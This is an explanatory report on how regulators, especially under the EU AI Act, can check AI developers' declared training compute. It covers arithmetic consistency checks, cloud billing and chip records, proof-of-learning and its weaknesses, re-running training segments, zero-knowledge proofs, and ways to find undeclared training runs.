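Anthropic scored zero on compute in the 2025 Index, but it has since published an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. He also said that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, the figure includes reinforcement learning.

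McCandlish's statement is informative, but it gives only an upper limit for most models, and he does not identify them. Another LessWrong user, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more. Comparing the figure with the EU's cumulative count would also require knowing whether the figure includes compute used to generate synthetic data. Anthropic has some interest in the statement, since McCandlish used it to argue that algorithms now contribute much of the progress and that rules should not rely on compute alone. However, he also supported lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

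If the limit is right, it casts doubt on estimates that rely on trends. The fivefold trend gives 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a record model in mid-2026, at least 25 times what most of that year's Claude models took. In 2025, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, which now looks high unless other developers used far more compute than Anthropic did.

A company's budget limits the compute of its models, but the limit is so high that it is almost useless for estimating any one of them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, at roughly $160 million, would be under 2% of that.

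In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure, the perplexity of its base models, which is how badly they predict text. Scaling laws connect perplexity to compute within one family of models trained in the same way, but not across several years, because training methods improve. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 could have reached that value with much less compute than GPT-4, and the published numbers don't show whether it did. They also leave out post-training, and they can shift when a developer changes how it divides text into tokens. An estimator could use them as one more benchmark, but only after fitting a curve to models whose compute is known, and no compute figures are available for OpenAI's recent models.

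## Checking a developer's compute claim

A developer's compute statement can mislead by giving the wrong figure for a declared model or by leaving out a training run. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems because they need different evidence. A regulator can check a declared figure by testing whether it is consistent with the tokens, chips and hours. To rule out an undeclared run, the regulator has to know about every large cluster and what ran on each one.

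### Public numbers

Suppose a developer declares 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a language model with 100 billion active parameters and 13.3 trillion training tokens. It has also said that it used 10,000 H100s for 70 days. The operation count matches the declared total:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (13.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The chip-time, at the usual 40% utilization, gives three times as much:

10,000 × 70 × 86,400 s × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

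The EU's threshold lies between the two. The operation count only weakly supports the declared figure, because the developer probably used the same formula.

The declared figure implies a low utilization of 13%, but Beam's pre-training utilization was about 14% including restarts, so the developer could be telling the truth. A declared figure that was too high would be easier to judge. For example, 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have required the chips to run at 134% of their 16-bit peak.

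Whether a known cluster could have completed a training run in the time available depends on the speed assumed for its chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilization. If the 34% is applied to the H100's 16-bit peak, about 38,000 are enough. A regulator who looked only at clusters of 60,000 or more would miss some smaller ones that could do the run.

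Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare the hardware estimate with the operation count. They treat a difference of up to a factor of two as normal and a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. The invented developer's discrepancy falls between the two. A tolerance of ten is too loose near a threshold, since a developer could declare 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run of 8 × 10²⁵ and still pass.

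Electricity use is another check on the hours. Running 10,000 H100s for 70 days takes about 17 gigawatt-hours, including the servers and the building. If the developer claimed that the run lasted only 23 days, its numbers would agree with one another, but its electricity use would be three times what a 23-day run needs. Electricity use is much less helpful for judging utilization, because a chip's power draw doesn't rise in proportion to the arithmetic it performs. A developer that also falsified its electricity figure would pass all of these checks.

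### Records from cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already keep records that could expose a false figure. Heim and colleagues sort them by how easily a customer could distort them:

- **Billing records** show which chips a customer had and for how long. Customers can hardly alter them.
- **Cluster measurements** cover power use and traffic between machines. Customers could disguise these, probably at some cost in speed.
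- **Chip measurements** cover activity in the processor and memory. Some providers collect them, and customers could disguise them at a similar cost.
- **Code and training data** would show the most, but providers normally can't inspect them.

These records can support compute accounting, which estimates how much compute a customer used, and workload classification, which works out what the customer used it for, such as training a model or serving users.

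Billing records alone give an upper limit on compute. The invented developer's 16.8 million H100-hours could have produced 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak. Counters inside the chips give a closer figure. If they recorded about 10²⁵ operations, the declared total would look right and the run would just have been slow. If they recorded 2.4 × 10²⁵, the developer would have to explain what the extra operations were for. This count is still an upper limit on the training run's compute, since some operations may belong to other work.

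Classifiers identify a job by its patterns of chip use and network traffic. A large pre-training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular traffic between them and little to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of over 3,000 jobs. They warn that real jobs would be more varied, because researchers mostly created such test jobs themselves, and that a 5% error rate may be too high. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were reportable training runs, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would correctly flag about 10 jobs and wrongly flag about 50.

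A developer could also split a model's training between two providers, so that each sees a total below the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the FLOP/s available to each customer as well as the total FLOP. A customer with enough FLOP/s to pass the threshold within a few months would attract attention even if it left before reaching it.

Provider records are less independent when the developer owns the data centre or has close ties to its owner. The EU may also be unable to obtain them. Erben and colleagues note that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so they suggest that the EU could encourage developers to request the records and submit them as proof.

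### Re-running parts of the training

If the developer cooperates, an auditor can repeat part of the training run. Developers routinely save checkpoints, so the auditor can load one, train on the data the developer says came next, and compare the result with the following checkpoint.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* as a way to prove who trained a model. The developer logs the checkpoints and the order of the data, and the auditor repeats only some of the training steps to limit the computation. The paper's analysis suggested that faking such a log would take at least as much work as training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included all of the original researchers, found ways to fake logs with less work and concluded that a provably secure version would need advances in the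 theory of deep learning.

Proof-of-learning was also designed for a different opponent, a thief who wants to claim a model without paying to train it. A developer hiding compute from a regulator has already trained the model and may be willing to spend a lot on a false log. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a method designed for this harder case, with two added defences.

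The developer has to derive the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data from a cryptographic hash of the dataset, a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. This makes it very hard to construct a different dataset that appears to produce the same model. The auditor then tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that supposedly came just before it. A model predicts text it has recently trained on slightly better than text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any training the auditor re-runs.

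Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter model trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and checked the memorisation effect on public models of up to 1 billion parameters:

- **Joining two runs to hide what happened in between:** The weights jumped at the join, and the model showed no memory of the earlier data.
- **Inventing checkpoints between two real ones:** The invented checkpoints failed the memory test.
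- **Claiming more data than the model trained on:** The memory test picked up even small omissions. The auditor could then confirm them by re-running the segment.
- **Training on extra, undeclared data:** The memory test missed this, because the auditor didn't know what to test for. Re-running the affected segment revealed it.

Undeclared data matters most for a compute threshold because a developer that trains on more tokens than it reports also understates its compute. Re-running part of the training can catch this only if the auditor picks a segment that contains extra data. If the invented developer saved 100 checkpoints, re-running five of the 100 segments would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $640,000 of chip time at $2 an hour and 35% utilization. If half of the segments contained extra data, an auditor choosing five at random would have a 97% chance of picking at least one of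 them. If only ten did, the chance would be 42%. Large additions to a few segments also make the weights change unusually fast there, so the auditor can target those segments, but Choi and colleagues concede that modest additions to a few segments would go undetected.

The main experiment took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer can't set the order of data the model hasn't generated yet. For a model like Grok 4, that could leave about half of the compute unchecked.

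Re-running training is also difficult in practice because two chips can round the same calculation differently. An honest repeat therefore doesn't match exactly, and the auditor has to allow some error, which a dishonest developer could exploit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) removes the mismatch by having the developer train in higher precision and save the rounding decisions for the auditor. This slows training and takes extra storage, and the researchers left distributed training across many machines for future work.

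The audit also requires the weights and data, which are usually a developer's most valuable secrets. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust, with no permanent storage and no outside connection. The auditor would receive only hashes and the result.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. A proof covering every training step would not depend on sampling, and the developer could keep its weights and data private. But the developer has to generate the proof, which takes work proportional to the number of training steps (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025).

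That work is already heavy for small models. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving each step in under a second, but for a network with 10 million parameters and 64 examples per step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite another system that needs about 15 minutes per step for an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' experiment would take more than six months, even if a larger model took no longer per step. Training is harder to prove than inference because the proof must also cover the backward pass, the optimizer's state and the random choice of data, as *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains.

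Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses test text that the developer couldn't have prepared for, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Proofs for the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training lasted, but the proof contains no direct evidence of how much compute training used. At best, it gives a regulator a trustworthy test score for making a very rough estimate of that compute.

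### Explaining a threefold gap

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper, describe how to compare a cluster's total use with the work its owner has declared. One method converts the declared operations into chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × highest plausible utilization)

At 50% utilization, the invented developer's 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP accounts for 4.5 million of its 16.8 million H100-hours. The other 12.3 million would be enough for a hidden run of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues choose a high utilization so that a developer can't gain hidden capacity by running faster than the regulator assumed. But an honest developer with a slow run also fails the check. If the invented developer's logs confirmed utilization and lost time like Beam's, its declared run would account for 16.2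 million of the 16.8 million hours.

A second method is for the regulator to estimate from power measurements how many operations the chips performed, allow for recomputation, and compare the result with the declared figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Full recomputation adds only a third, so it could not explain the whole 50% gap. The estimate is also uncertain, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, clock speed, memory traffic and temperature. Baker and colleagues' third method is to check whether power and network patterns match those expected from the declared work, though a developer might be able to imitate the patterns.

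For the invented developer, the main explanations are:

| Explanation | Share of the gap it could explain | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: slow run with many restarts | All | Speed and restart logs; chip counters near 10²⁵ operations |
| Honest: recomputation | A factor of up to 1.3 | Training settings; a re-run segment with the same extra operations |
| Honest: other jobs on the cluster | All | Job records, with saved results that an auditor can reproduce |
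| Honest: activities that the counting rule excludes, such as a discarded branch | All | Checkpoints and logs for each activity |
| Dishonest: more training tokens than declared | All | Counters near 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations; re-run segments that don't match |
| Dishonest: a second, undeclared model | All | A job that looks like training but matches no declaration |
| Dishonest: invented jobs that fill the spare hours | All | Duplicate jobs, or results that an auditor can't reproduce |

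Chip counters are the best place to start because they can distinguish a slow run from a large one. They can't show whether extra compute was used for more tokens or for a second model, so checking that requires job records and re-running jobs. Invented jobs are harder to detect. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could submit the same job several times, or submit code containing calculations it never performed, which they consider the hardest to catch. They suggest checking for duplicates and requiring the developer to reproduce intermediate results.

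### Runs that nobody declared

These checks work only if the regulator knows about the cluster. To find unknown clusters, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also build a map of large clusters from company announcements, records of chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. The map matters most for clusters that companies own themselves, since these would not appear in a cloud provider's customer list.

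The reporting threshold for clusters affects what the map can show. The revoked American order set it at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. A cluster a tenth of that size could perform 10²⁵ operations in 33 days at 35% utilization, so the EU would need a much lower threshold.

Employees may notice a hidden run before any outsider does. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects involve hundreds of people. They propose that developers regularly send relevant staff to meet the inspectors in private, so that a whistleblower's visit doesn't stand out. These interviews could start with little preparation, whereas network taps and secure features inside chips still need substantial research. But the interviews may fail if the developer limits knowledge of the run to a few loyal employees.

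### The European Commission's powers

A developer that passes the EU's threshold must send the Commission the information needed to show that it has done so. Providers of general-purpose models must also document the model's design, training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request this documentation and further information. The Commission can therefore obtain the inputs for both an operation count and a hardware estimate, including utilization.

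Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101, the grounds for a fine include supplying incorrect or misleading information. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model directly and to request access to it, including its source code.

These powers give developers a reason to report honestly, but most of the information they yield comes from the developer. Erben and colleagues note that comparing a developer's numbers with each other can't rule out fraud, and that for direct verification the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware. The hypothetical developer's speed logs, for instance, could explain the whole gap, but the Commission would still want chip counters or a cloud provider's records to confirm them.
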